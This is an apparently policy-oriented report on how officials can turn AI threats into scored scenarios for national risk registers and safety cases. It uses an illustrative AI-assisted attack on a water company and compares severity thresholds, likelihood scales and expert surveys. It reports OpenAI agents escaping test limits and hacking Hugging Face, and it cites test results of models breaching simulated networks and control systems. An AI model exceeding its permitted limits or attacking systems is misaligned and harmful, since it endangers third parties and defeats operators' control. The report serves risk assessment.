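In February 2026, a parliamentarian asked whether the next register would include loss-of-control scenarios. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Jarvis (2026), a Cabinet Office minister, did not answer yes or no, but pointed out that the 2025 register referred to AI as a chronic risk and that a separate AI risk register at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology included loss-of-control scenarios. The July 2026 edition does not appear to have changed this. The UK government's guide to that edition still classes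 AI as a chronic risk, and none of the additions it describes concerns loss of control.

The government has written loss-of-control scenarios but keeps them apart from the assessment that compares national emergencies. That separation was easier to defend while the threat was hypothetical. In July 2026, several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, according to *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter from the chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. Narayan told Parliament in September that agents had taken consequential actions their operators did not intend in several incidents that summer.

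These were discrete events, as acute risks are. Hacking one company falls well short of a national emergency, so the incidents do not by themselves justify an entry in the register. A department that wants to propose one could still cite them as evidence.

The department would also have to define the event. The House of Lords Library reports that RAND, in a study for the government, recommended a clear, shared definition of loss of control and criteria for detecting it. Asked in Parliament for the science department's definition, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied that models could behave in unintended ways and that many experts took the possibility of loss of control seriously. The reply explains the concern, but an official couldn't use it to decide which events would count.

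### Turning "AI and cyberattacks" into a scenario

An official cannot estimate the likelihood of a subject as broad as "AI and cyberattacks". The new entry on water infrastructure in the UK's National Risk Register is a better starting point because it sets out a specific scenario. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* describes an attacker who gets into a water company's operational technology (the computers that control its physical equipment) and releases destructive malware. The company can no longer monitor or control its systems, and recovery could take several months. The register rates the impact as moderate, a band that includes up to 200 deaths and costs of hundreds of millions of pounds.

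The magazine's summary of the entry does not specify the attacker or what an AI model would contribute. The table adds both, along with the other elements a safety case needs. Its details are invented for illustration.

| Element | Choice for this scenario | Reason for specifying it |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Five criminals who have used ransomware but know nothing about industrial equipment | A hostile state might not need the model's help |
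| Target | The control systems of a water company with two million customers | Testers know what kind of network to simulate |
| Method | The gang enters the office network, crosses into the control systems and disables them | Testers can examine each step separately |
| Model's contribution | A publicly available model finds the way across and adapts the malware to the equipment | The developer knows where safeguards could stop the attack |
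| Scale | A million people lose tap water for a week, up to 200 die, and full recovery takes months | Officials can compare the harm with that of other threats |
| Period | The next two years | Forecasters know how far ahead to look |

A developer could respond by claiming that, with its safeguards on, the model does not enable people with this level of skill to get from an office network into a water company's control systems. Testers could check this on a simulated network, using volunteers with and without the model, or an AI agent working alone.

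Even if the attack succeeded in the simulation, the test would not show how many people a real attack would kill. That depends on whether the company could run its pumps by hand, how much clean water it had stored, and how quickly tankers arrived. The developer is unlikely to know these things, so the official has to get the information from the company and the department responsible for water.

### Mistakes to avoid

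A scenario is **too broad** if nobody could say what test result would count against it. For example, "Criminals use AI to attack infrastructure" is too broad because it covers everything from a badly written scam email to a national blackout.

A scenario can also be too narrow. Suppose the official had specified one brand of pump controller and one known software flaw. The developer could train its model to refuse questions about that flaw and pass the test, even though the model could still help someone attack a power station. The official can avoid this by listing the variations the scenario is meant to represent, such as other utilities, other ways of breaking in and a lone attacker. Testers can then choose some of these without telling the developer which. A variation needs its own scenario only if it calls for different tests or safeguards.

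**Double counting** is likely when several departments contribute to the long list. The police might submit the water attack as organised crime, the cyber agency as a cyberattack and the water department as an infrastructure failure. If all three entries stay on the list, the same deaths are counted three times in the total risk. The official should keep one entry and record the other departments' interest in it.

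The older British guide distinguishes two kinds of risks that occur together. Linked risks share a cause or cause one another, while compound risks make one another worse without sharing a cause. For example, malware that disables both water and power companies creates linked risks, while an attack on the water supply during an unrelated heatwave is a compound risk. The official can note such combinations under the original scenario and add a separate scenario only if the combination changes what the developer must test or prevent.

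Officials can also **compare unlike cases**, such as the worst plausible version of one threat and a feeble version of another. Cyberattacks will look far worse than persuasion campaigns, for example, if officials compare the water attack with a few hundred fake accounts that nobody reads.

The same mistake can occur within a single scenario when the likelihood and the severity refer to different events. An official might estimate how often criminals break into a water company's office computers, then combine that figure with the deaths expected when a million people lose their water.

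Slow-moving harms are harder to write as worst cases because they may have no single event at their center. Under the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's document, departments were to describe a chronic risk as an increase over a specified period. An official could treat fraud the same way, for example with a scenario in which criminals' use of AI models doubles the country's annual losses within two years.

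## Judging how severe each threat would be

Once officials have written a threat as a scenario, they can judge its severity. They need a scale for comparing scenarios and a threshold for how much harm puts a threat on the list. Britain publishes a scale, and American state laws and at least one AI company have set numerical thresholds.

### How Britain scores harm

The UK government's *National Risk Register 2025* (2025) describes seven dimensions of impact:

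- human welfare, including deaths, injuries, illness, evacuation and shelter
- behaviour, including public outrage and changes in how people act
- essential services, such as water, energy, healthcare and banking
- the economy, including lost working hours
- the environment
- security, meaning the effect on the police, armed forces, borders and courts
- international effects, such as damage to the country's foreign relations

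The department that owns a risk scores each dimension from 0 to 5, according to the scope, scale and duration of the harm. The 2025 edition gives the bands for three of the measures:

| Score | Deaths | Casualties | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, minor | 1–8 | 1–18 | Millions of pounds |
| 2, limited | 9–40 | 17–80 | Tens of millions |
| 3, moderate | 41–200 | 81–400 | Hundreds of millions |
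| 4, significant | 201–1,000 | 400–2,000 | Billions |
| 5, catastrophic | More than 1,000 | More than 2,000 | Tens of billions |

The small overlaps between the casualty bands are in the original. The 2026 edition's "moderate" band, as Infosecurity Magazine reports it, has the same upper limits.

Each step up the scale means about five times as many deaths and ten times the cost. A score of 4 therefore means about 25 times as many deaths as a score of 2, or 100 times the cost.

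The top band has no upper limit, so an attack that kills 1,100 people gets the same score as a pandemic that kills half a million. This is a weakness for judging AI threats, because much of the concern is about the worst outcomes. An official could continue the pattern with a score of 6 for more than 5,000 deaths and 7 for more than 25,000.

Scores can also change a lot between editions. The UK government's *National Risk Register* (2023) put the failure of water infrastructure in the lowest band for impact. The government's guide to the 2026 edition puts it in the highest, because further analysis found much greater effects on essential services. If officials can misjudge a failure of the water supply by this much, their first scores for AI threats will be rough. They can show this by giving a range, as the 2026 register does for a widespread digital outage, whose impact it rates anywhere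 from moderate to catastrophic.

### Where laws and companies set the bar

California's SB 53 covers risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, a copy of the law in AGORA's database of AI policies). An earlier draft set the threshold at 100 people, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

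New York's legislators also lowered their casualty threshold. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) gives the original threshold as 100 deaths or 1 billion dollars in damage. The final version, which the governor signed in March 2026, sets it at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or damage of 1 billion dollars or more, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2026).

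OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a much higher threshold, defining severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI chose a high threshold so that the gravest risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and says its other safety work covers many lesser harms.

Ortega uses a similar benchmark to compare industries. He argues that frontier AI belongs with nuclear power, aviation and research on dangerous pathogens because the worst case in each could kill at least thousands of people within months. An official could also use this benchmark to test individual threats, though Ortega doesn't propose that. The test would be demanding, since two of his own historical examples fall short of it. The 1977 collision of two airliners in Tenerife killed 583 people, and a Soviet anthrax leak killed 68 within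 six weeks.

Suppose the attack on a water company kills 200 people, seriously injures few others and costs $5 billion. The table applies each bar to this event to show how much the choice of bar matters. Two of the bars come from earlier in the report: the 1,000-death objective that Buhl and colleagues use as an illustration, and the threshold that the reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case chose.

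| Source of the bar | People | Money | Does the attack reach it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property damage | Yes, on deaths |
| New York's RAISE Act | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | At least $1 billion | Yes, on both |
| Reviewers of DeepMind's case | 100 to 1,000 killed, or thousands of casualties | More than $1 billion | Yes, on both |
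| UK register, "significant" | 201 to 1,000 killed | Billions of pounds | Yes on cost, but one death short |
| UK register, "catastrophic" | More than 1,000 killed | Tens of billions of pounds | No |
| Buhl and colleagues | 1,000 or more killed | None given | No |
| Ortega | Thousands killed within months | None given | No |
| OpenAI | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | No |

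The attack's cost of 5 billion dollars is about one-fortieth of 200 billion, a low reading of OpenAI's figure for economic damage. But if the attack also made 3,000 people gravely ill, it would meet OpenAI's definition, which counts grave injuries together with deaths. The deaths are enough to meet California's threshold for harm, but the 5 billion dollars might not be, because the law counts damage to property and much of the cost could be lost working time. The state laws also have conditions about what the model did, which this attack might not meet.

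Governments label severity differently, so officials who compare lists from different countries should compare the numbers rather than the labels. An attack that killed 60 people would be large enough for California's definition of "catastrophic risk", but Britain would rate its death toll as only "moderate".

For a government, it would be hard to defend a bar as high as OpenAI's.

An attack that killed 200 people would be the deadliest in Britain since the Lockerbie bombing of 1988, and the public would expect a national security case to have considered it. A threshold of 50 deaths would cover such an attack but would also let in many more threats, each of which takes reviewers months. A threshold in the low hundreds of deaths seems a reasonable compromise for a large country, if officials apply it to the worst plausible version of every threat. Smaller countries may need lower thresholds,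 since a $1 billion loss that would barely register in California's economy would be a serious blow to Malta's.

### Speed, spread and reversibility

Two events with the same death toll can differ in severity if one is faster, more widespread or harder to reverse. A faster event leaves people less time to respond once the harm begins. Spread matters because help usually comes from unaffected places. If criminals disable one water company, its neighbours can send tankers, but if they disable ten on the same day, there may be no tankers to spare. Harm is also more severe when nobody can repair it later. Engineers can rebuild a water company's computer systems, but nobody can recall instructions for making a weapon once they have circulated online.

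The British scores reflect spread through the scope of the harm and reversibility partly through its duration, but they have no separate score for speed. Recording all three separately is useful because they affect what a developer has to prove. Safeguards have to work the first time against a harm that would be over in minutes, whereas the developer may be able to notice a harm that builds up over a year and restrict the model. Restricting it is no longer possible if the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), because other people can keep running their own copies.

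OpenAI combines speed and reversibility in one of its five criteria for the capabilities it tracks most closely. The harm must be "instantaneous or irremediable", meaning that people feel it immediately or that no feasible measure could remedy it. The water attack meets this criterion because its effects are immediate. A slower harm meets it only if it is irreversible. OpenAI tracks AI self-improvement partly because it thinks a rapid acceleration in AI research, though it would not directly kill anyone, could be hard to follow and impossible to undo.

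### Why slow harms are hard to place

The period over which officials count deaths can greatly change how severe an event appears, as the Chernobyl nuclear accident shows. By the figures Ortega cites, the accident killed about two dozen people within roughly a month, while one estimate puts the eventual cancer deaths at 4,000. It therefore falls far short of "thousands within months", though it may have killed thousands over a longer period.

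British officials have left some very large harms unscored because they happen gradually. The 2023 register says that antimicrobial resistance kills an estimated 7,600 people a year in the UK and that serious and organised crime costs at least 37 billion pounds a year. Either figure would be in the top band if a single event caused it, but the government treats both as chronic risks, so neither has an entry in the register. If AI raised the cost of organised crime by 10 percent, the extra 3.7 billion pounds a year would be in the "significant" band, but organised crime would still have no entry. California's law has a similar gap, because a model could help criminals steal 2 billion dollars from 200,000 people without any single incident coming near the threshold.

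An official can score a slow harm by adding it up over a fixed period, but the choice of period can decide the result. If AI added 600 million pounds a year to the cost of fraud, the harm would be moderate over one year, significant over five and catastrophic over twenty. A permanent harm is even harder to score because its total keeps growing. Using the same period for every slow harm, perhaps ten years, at least stops departments from choosing whichever period suits them. The official can note separately whether the harm would continue afterwards.

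### Comparing deaths with damage to elections, trust or sovereignty

Some of the worst harms to a country cause no deaths and little financial loss. A foreign government might use a model to run thousands of false personas and change the result of a national election. People might stop believing official warnings after seeing so many convincing fakes. A government might come to depend so heavily on a foreign company's AI that it could no longer refuse the company's demands, which would be a loss of sovereignty even if no system failed.

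Thresholds based on deaths and money can't measure these harms directly. The British dimensions do better, and the 2026 register has an entry on interference in democratic processes, which includes attacks on election infrastructure and "deterioration of the online information space". But public outrage is a poor measure of damage to an election. Voters won't be outraged by a foreign operation they never discover, so a successful operation could score lower than a bungled one. The older British guide published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry also warned that risks scoring 0 in several categories were unlikely to qualify, which counts against any threat that does grave damage of only one kind.

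One solution is to convert every harm into money. Governments already do this when they decide whether a safer road junction is worth the cost, and it would allow officials to add up deaths, injuries and lost output. The difficulty is choosing the prices. Existing thresholds imply very different ones:

- In the British bands, "significant" begins at just over 200 deaths or 1 billion pounds, which implies about 5 million pounds per death.
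- The California and New York thresholds imply about 20 million dollars per person killed or seriously injured.
- OpenAI's threshold implies something like 100 million dollars per person.

These figures are probably by-products of choosing round numbers, but they show how much the dollar value assigned to each death matters. At 20 million dollars each, the 200 deaths in the water attack count for 4 billion dollars, slightly less than the attack's economic cost. At 100 million each, they count for 20 billion, four times the economic cost. An election is even harder to price. People disagree about what a fair one is worth, and many would object to pricing it at all. Any figure would depend on somebody's political judgement, but its apparent precision would make that hard to see.

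Officials could instead keep a separate scale for each kind of harm and never convert one into another. A scale for elections might run from a false rumour that officials correct before polling day to a foreign state deciding who governs. Separate scales show what each threat would damage, but they settle a comparison only when one threat is at least as bad as the other on every scale. When one threat is worse for lives and the other is worse for elections, someone still has to decide which is more severe.

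The formula for combining the scales implicitly determines whether one extreme harm outweighs several moderate ones. In 2015, the UK government calculated overall impact as the average of five scores. The 2026 guide says that the most severe consequences drive the score. Suppose a stolen election scores 5 on one of seven dimensions and 0 on the rest, while a smaller water attack scores 3 on all seven. The water attack is far worse if the scores are averaged (3 against 0.7), but the stolen election is worse if only the highest score counts (5 against 3).

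Ministers could make the judgement openly, for example by stating that they regard a foreign state changing the result of a national election as at least as severe as an attack that kills 1,000 people. Parliament and the public could then argue with them. The objection is that ministers are not neutral, least of all about elections. A government that had benefited from foreign interference would have a reason to rate it as minor, and a new government could reverse the judgement even if the threat had not changed.

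Separate scales combined with a published ministerial judgement seem the best of these options. Officials would score each kind of harm on its own scale, and ministers would publish the qualifying score for each scale in advance. Ministers would have less opportunity to exclude an inconvenient threat if they set these scores before seeing how particular threats rate. They should let a threat qualify on a single scale, because otherwise one that could end free elections but kill nobody would never get onto the list.

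## Judging likelihood when there is little precedent

A severe threat can be so unlikely that a developer should spend its time on something else. Officials therefore need to estimate likelihood, even for threats that have never happened. Britain's risk register also has a scale for likelihood, although most of the risks it lists have a longer history than AI threats do.

### The British scale

The UK government scores likelihood from 1 to 5. Each score represents the chance that the reasonable worst-case scenario happens at least once within a set period.

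| Score | Chance within the period | As odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% | Less than 1 in 500 |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 1 in 500 to 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 1–5% | 1 in 100 to 1 in 20 |
| 4 | 5–25% | 1 in 20 to 1 in 4 |
| 5 | Above 25% | More than 1 in 4 |

The Cabinet Office explains that the top band starts at only 25 percent because all the risks in the assessment are fairly unlikely. A pandemic scores 4. The likelihood scores cover five years for accidents and natural hazards but only two for malicious threats, which can change much more quickly.

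The different periods make the scores harder to compare. A cyberattack with a 5 percent chance of happening in two years has about a 12 percent chance of happening in five, if the yearly chance stays the same. Yet it gets the same score as a flood with a 5 percent chance of happening in five years. An official comparing AI threats should use one period for all of them. Two years is the better choice, even for accidents and loss of control, because models change so fast.

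### Why attackers need a different method

Departments estimate the likelihood of floods and accidents from models and data, such as decades of river levels. This works less well for attackers, who choose their targets, respond to defences and acquire new tools. For malicious threats, British officials instead judge the attacker's intent and capability and the target's vulnerability, and combine these into one percentage. All three matter because, for example, a hostile state may be able to cut off a city's water but have no reason to do so in peacetime.

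In the water scenario, the model mainly increases the gang's capability, since the gang knows nothing about industrial equipment. It could also affect intent, because criminals may try an attack that has become easy. It could raise or lower vulnerability, since water companies can also use AI to find and fix their own flaws.

Loss of control may involve no attacker, and so no attacker's intent to assess. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) suggests a substitute: the system's propensities, meaning how inclined it is to use its dangerous capabilities. Evaluators need to know these to judge whether the capabilities will cause harm. The document calls the science of evaluating both capabilities and propensities "nascent" and notes that people often discover unexpected propensities only after deployment. An official could treat weak monitoring by the developer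 as the equivalent of a target's vulnerability.

### Capability tests

AISI's December 2026 tests are strong evidence of what models can do. GPT-6.2 Astra broke through the simulated company network every time, at a median cost of 168 dollars. GPT-6 Astra, released earlier, also succeeded in every run it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

AISI said the results supported the "Critical" rating that OpenAI had given both Astra models for cyber capability. OpenAI uses this rating for a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. The rating does not measure how likely an attack is, since a model could receive it while kept in a laboratory where no criminal could use it.

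The test conditions also differed from those of a real attack. As well as having no safeguards to get past, the models faced no defenders, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. The lack of defenders may have helped the models considerably. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an earlier evaluation by the security company Irregular, reports that the model had a success rate of 100 percent in simulated network attacks but only 52 percent in evasion, or avoiding detection. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, had done almost as well at evasion, scoring 51 percent.

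Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets, but the model later succeeded against AISI's hardened network. The testers used different targets, so both results can be right. An official who had read only one result could have badly misjudged the model's abilities.

Another of AISI's tests is closer to the water scenario. According to the news story *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated attack on an industrial control system, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. At most, this suggests how often an attack might succeed if somebody with similar access to the model attacked a similar system. It does not mean that a water attack has a 30 percent chance of happening, because that also depends on how many people would try, which the test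 did not measure.

### Incident trends

Incidents show what people actually do with AI. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. The agency said these attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than earlier ones, but not novel. It also said good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

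This is good evidence that criminals want to use AI for attacks and that some will buy access from resellers when they can't get it legitimately. It is much weaker evidence about the water scenario, in which the gang must defeat a company's defences and then disable unfamiliar equipment. A rise in small attacks doesn't show how often such a large attack will succeed.

The counts are uncertain. Defenders miss some attacks and cannot always tell whether an attacker used AI. Reports may also rise because people have started looking for these attacks. A trend that began in September covers less than three months, which is little data for a two-year forecast.

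The absence of incidents can be just as hard to interpret. Suppose a country has gone 20 years without a cyberattack that cut off water to a million people. If the chance of such an attack had been 14 percent a year, there would have been about a 1 in 20 chance of seeing none in that time. A 14 percent yearly chance is a 26 percent chance over two years, which is in the top British band. So 20 years without an attack isn't enough to confidently rule out even the highest likelihood score, and attackers had no capable AI models for most of that period.

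### Expert surveys

Officials can also ask experts for their estimates. The Strategist's *AI’s national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025) describes an Australian survey of 64 experts in AI and governance, which applied Britain's method to five threats:

- AI agents that are incompetent or untrustworthy
- agents that exceed their authority or pursue goals their users did not set
- misuse of models with published weights
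- easier access to dangerous capabilities, such as building CBRN weapons
- loss of control

For each threat, the experts estimated the chance that it would cause more than nine deaths or cost more than 20 million dollars within five years, and how severe the harm would be if it occurred. They estimated a 40 to 50 percent chance for access to dangerous capabilities, which they expected to cause 201 to 1,000 deaths or 2 to 20 billion dollars of damage a year in Australia. They estimated a 10 to 20 percent chance for loss of control. The Strategist concludes that loss of control is comparable to a pandemic in likelihood and consequence.

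The British and Australian percentages describe events of very different sizes, even though the numbers match. The British register gives a 5 to 25 percent chance over five years to a pandemic that makes up to half the population ill, whereas the Australian figure of 10 to 20 percent covers any loss of control that kills ten people or costs slightly more than 20 million dollars. An AI agent that bankrupted one medium-sized company could qualify. An official who combined the Australian figure with the consequences of a pandemic would probably overstate the risk, because small disasters are usually more common than huge ones. For a fair comparison, the survey would have needed to ask about a loss of control as harmful as the register's pandemic.

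*AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent survey of 111 American national security practitioners, conducted between April and July 2026. The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, ran it with support from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. Of the respondents, 87 percent had worked for the US government, and half of those had worked there for at least ten years.

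| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| How likely is AI to operate outside human control within ten years? | The median was 33%, and the middle half of answers ran from 15% to 75% |
| How likely is AI to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050? | 26% of respondents said at least 10%; most gave a lower figure |
| How likely is AI to cause human extinction within 50 years? | Most respondents said less than 1% |

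The median answer was 33 percent, but respondents disagreed sharply, with answers clustered towards the high and low ends. Some of this disagreement may have arisen because the question set no minimum level of harm. One respondent might have imagined an agent escaping from a test for an afternoon, and another a permanent takeover. The survey closed on 15 July, six days before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face. On the loosest reading of the question, that incident already counts as the kind of event it asked about.

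If the yearly chance is constant, a 33 percent chance over ten years is about 18 percent over five, which falls within the Australian range. But the Australian experts were estimating harm above a threshold, while the Americans were estimating a loss of control that might do no harm, so the overlap doesn't mean that the two surveys confirm each other.

The respondents may also have been more worried than their colleagues. The institute invited 350 people through professional networks, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues say their sample probably overrepresents people who consider AI an important policy issue. Experience in national security also does not necessarily make someone good at estimating probabilities. Seventeen respondents gave inconsistent forecasts for the arrival of human-level AI and its successors. It would be inconsistent, for example, to give a 50 percent chance by 2030 but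 only a 10 percent chance by 2032.

Even when specialists estimate each risk separately, their combined estimates may be implausible. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) consulted 272 experts, who rated likelihood and severity only for risks within their expertise. MIT's summary of the study, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, reports that they gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10 percent chance of causing catastrophic outcomes. If those 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be above 85 percent. The figure implied by their answers could be much lower, because the risks may overlap or share causes. An official who collects estimates one threat at a time should still show the experts the combined result and ask whether they believe it.

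### Estimating a chain of events

An estimate is easier to check if the official divides the scenario into steps. The official then gives each step a conditional probability, meaning the chance that it happens if all the earlier steps have happened. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole scenario. The table shows this calculation for the water attack over two years, with figures invented for illustration.

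| Step | Chance if the earlier steps happen | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| A gang of this kind makes a serious attempt on a water company | 50% | 50% |
| It gets useful help from a model despite the safeguards | 80% | 40% |
| It enters the company's office network | 50% | 20% |
| It crosses into the control systems and disables them | 5% | 1% |
| A million people lose tap water for a week | 30% | 0.3% |

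The result is 0.3 percent, or about 1 in 330, which scores 2 on the British scale.

The fourth step is the hardest to estimate. An official who trusts incident reports might choose 5 percent because the attacks so far have not been novel, while a colleague who trusts capability tests might choose 50 percent because models have broken into a hardened network and disabled a simulated control system. With the colleague's figure, the answer rises to 3 percent and the score to 3. If the true figure were 0.5 percent, the answer would fall to 0.03 percent and the score to 1.

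A tenfold change in the estimate for any step changes the final answer tenfold, even if the official has estimated the other steps carefully. Reporting a range, here from 0.03 to 3 percent, is therefore more honest than reporting a single figure. British officials do something similar by giving each score a confidence rating and drawing a line on the chart to show the uncertainty. The official can also see which research would help most, in this case a test of the fourth step on a realistic water company network, with the model's safeguards on and people defending the network.

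The method can go wrong if the official forgets that each probability is conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded. A gang that has already broken into the office network is probably more skilled than most, so the average gang's chance of crossing into the control systems would be too low for the fourth step.

Splitting the scenario into too many steps can also make it look less likely than it is. Ten steps with an 80 percent chance each give a combined probability of 11 percent. If people are reluctant to call any step nearly certain, every extra step lowers the estimate.

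The number of attempts also matters. In the table, each serious attempt has a 0.6 percent chance of cutting off the water. If AI made such attacks so cheap that ten gangs tried, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 6 percent, which scores 4. This assumes the attempts are independent. If all the gangs relied on the same software flaw, one update could stop them all. Still, cheaper and more persistent attacks could raise the likelihood considerably even if no attacker became more skilled.

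### Is a plausible catastrophe enough?

For rare, extreme threats, even a rough probability range may be hard to defend. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) sorts loss-of-control scenarios by how severe and lasting they would be, without estimating how likely they are. Some people would choose threats for a safety case the same way, and would include an unprecedented catastrophe if it is plausible.

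One argument against requiring a probability is that any figure would be a guess that looks like a measurement. Another is that the requirement favours familiar threats, because they have records. Waiting for a record is also dangerous if a threat's first occurrence could do irreversible harm. Finally, the exact figure may not matter when the stakes are high enough. A 0.01 percent chance of 10 million deaths means 1,000 deaths on average, whereas a 0.3 percent chance of an attack on a water system that kills 200 people means 0.6.

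The main objection is that almost any threat would qualify if it only had to be plausible, with no probability attached. A novelist could write a coherent story about many AI catastrophes, and adding detail can make a story more convincing even though it makes the events less likely. The argument from high stakes has the same weakness. A one in a billion chance of killing all 8 billion people means 8 deaths on average, so a threat that hardly anyone believes in would outrank the water attack.

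People who judge plausibility are, in practice, roughly estimating probability. British officials, for example, exclude highly unlikely extremes from their worst-case scenarios, which requires some idea of what is unlikely.

It is sometimes possible to estimate the likelihood of an event that has no precedent. According to the foreword to the survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, the physicist Arthur Compton had to estimate in 1942 the probability that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. Physicists could calculate how the reaction would behave. There is no comparable theory of how advanced AI systems will behave, so estimates of the likelihood of losing control of them will be much rougher.

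Plausibility alone is too weak a test. Officials can ask for a chain of events, some evidence that each step could happen, and a rough probability range for the whole chain, without insisting on a precise figure.

Loss of control would pass this test, though the range of likelihood estimates would be very wide. Capability tests show that models can break into well-protected networks, and the Hugging Face incident showed that agents sometimes go beyond their limits. There is less evidence about whether people would fail to stop such a system before it caused mass harm. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked whether operators could detect a misbehaving agent, intervene and restore safe behaviour. Of those who answered, 48 percent said it depended entirely on implementation, and 26 percent thought it would be difficult or impossible. A scenario in which a model discovers new laws of physics and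 uses them to build a weapon would fail the test unless somebody produced evidence for its central step.

An official who accepts rough ranges still has to decide how low a probability is low enough to ignore. The British scale doesn't help much, because its lowest band includes chances of both 1 in 600 and 1 in a billion. For threats that could kill millions, the official could extend the pattern with new bands starting below 0.04 percent and 0.008 percent.

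Where to stop is partly a question of values, and practitioners disagree about it. Asked in the American survey how much risk of catastrophe society should accept in return for the benefits of leading in AI, 35 percent of respondents set the limit below 1 percent, 26 percent set it at 5 percent or higher, and 24 percent were too uncertain to give one. Only 56 people gave definite answers to both this question and the one about a catastrophe before 2050, and 61 percent of them put the risk at or above their own limit.

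## Judging what the model adds and whether a safety case can help

A threat can be both severe and likely and still not belong in a safety case. For example, a hostile state might use a ship's anchor to cut the undersea cables that carry a country's internet traffic. An AI model would add little to that threat, and no safeguard on the model would protect the cables. An official therefore also has to judge each scenario's marginal risk and tractability.

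### The criteria that OpenAI and Meta use

Two AI companies have published unusually explicit criteria for choosing threats. These criteria have no legal force, and a company has an interest in keeping its list short, but they provide official definitions to work from.

OpenAI adopted five criteria in April 2025, based partly on four that Meta (2025) had published two months earlier. Meta has since revised its criteria in its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, dated April 2026. A risk must meet all of a company's criteria to qualify.

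| Criterion | OpenAI, April 2025 | Meta, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | OpenAI can identify a causal path from frontier AI to severe harm | The same for a catastrophic outcome, and testers can simulate at least one scenario on the path |
| Measurable | OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for the harm | No separate criterion |
| Severe | A plausible scenario would cause harm above OpenAI's threshold | Called "catastrophic": large-scale, devastating and potentially irreversible |
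| Net new | People cannot already cause the outcome at that scale, with that attacker or at that cost, using existing tools (such as those of 2021) and no frontier AI | The same, using existing tools and no general-purpose AI |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm immediately, or no feasible measure could remedy it | The same |

Meta has no separate criterion for measurability, but it requires that testers be able to simulate a scenario, which has much the same effect. Neither company asks whether its own safeguards could reduce the threat, so an official who borrows these criteria will have to add that question.

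OpenAI calls the capabilities that meet all five criteria "Tracked Categories" and tests for them before each major release. The three Tracked Categories are biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement. Capabilities that don't meet all five criteria but could still contribute to severe harm go into "Research Categories", which work like a watch list. These include acting alone for long periods, deliberately underperforming in tests, undermining safeguards, and helping to build nuclear weapons. OpenAI deals with persuasion outside this framework.

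Meta applies similar criteria but gets a different list, which covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks (including large-scale fraud) and loss of control. Meta already assesses whether a model can evade monitoring or behave differently when it is being tested, whereas OpenAI left the nearest equivalents in its Research Categories. The criteria leave a lot to judgement. Meta added loss of control to its own list between 2025 and 2026, although its criteria had barely changed.

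Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) reviewed the frameworks of 12 companies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They singled out OpenAI and Meta for publishing criteria, but found that neither had explained why the excluded categories did not meet them. An official can avoid this omission by recording which criterion each excluded threat failed and on what evidence.

OpenAI's criteria may not last much longer. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework because it no longer fitted the systems OpenAI was building. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) still used the same three Tracked Categories that November.

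OpenAI also drew up a second list to comply with the law. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, covers all four threats that the EU's Code requires, including manipulation. It sets the threshold for severe harm at more than 50 deaths or 1 billion dollars, far below the one in the company's own framework. OpenAI therefore assesses some threats because governments require it to, rather than because they meet its five criteria.

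### Whether the threat is new

Whether a threat is "net new" depends heavily on how the official wrote the scenario. The water attack is new for the gang in the scenario, but a hostile state could probably carry it out without a model.

This gives whoever writes a scenario a lot of influence, because they can make almost any threat look new by assuming an incompetent enough attacker, or almost none by assuming a superpower. The official should ask the police or intelligence agencies which attackers might realistically attempt the attack, and choose the least skilled of them.

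Conventional attacks (those using guns, vehicles or homemade bombs) are a real threat but score low on novelty. The US Government Accountability Office's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) found that widely used AI models could produce information that would help someone plan such an attack. But people have planned these attacks without AI for more than a century. In July 2005, for example, four men killed 52 people on London's transport network.

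The "net new" criterion is cruder than marginal risk, because it depends only on whether people could already cause a particular outcome. Suppose a country suffers two conventional attacks a year, which kill ten people each on average, and AI makes planning so much easier that attacks rise to three a year. None of the attacks is of a new kind, but AI has added ten deaths a year.

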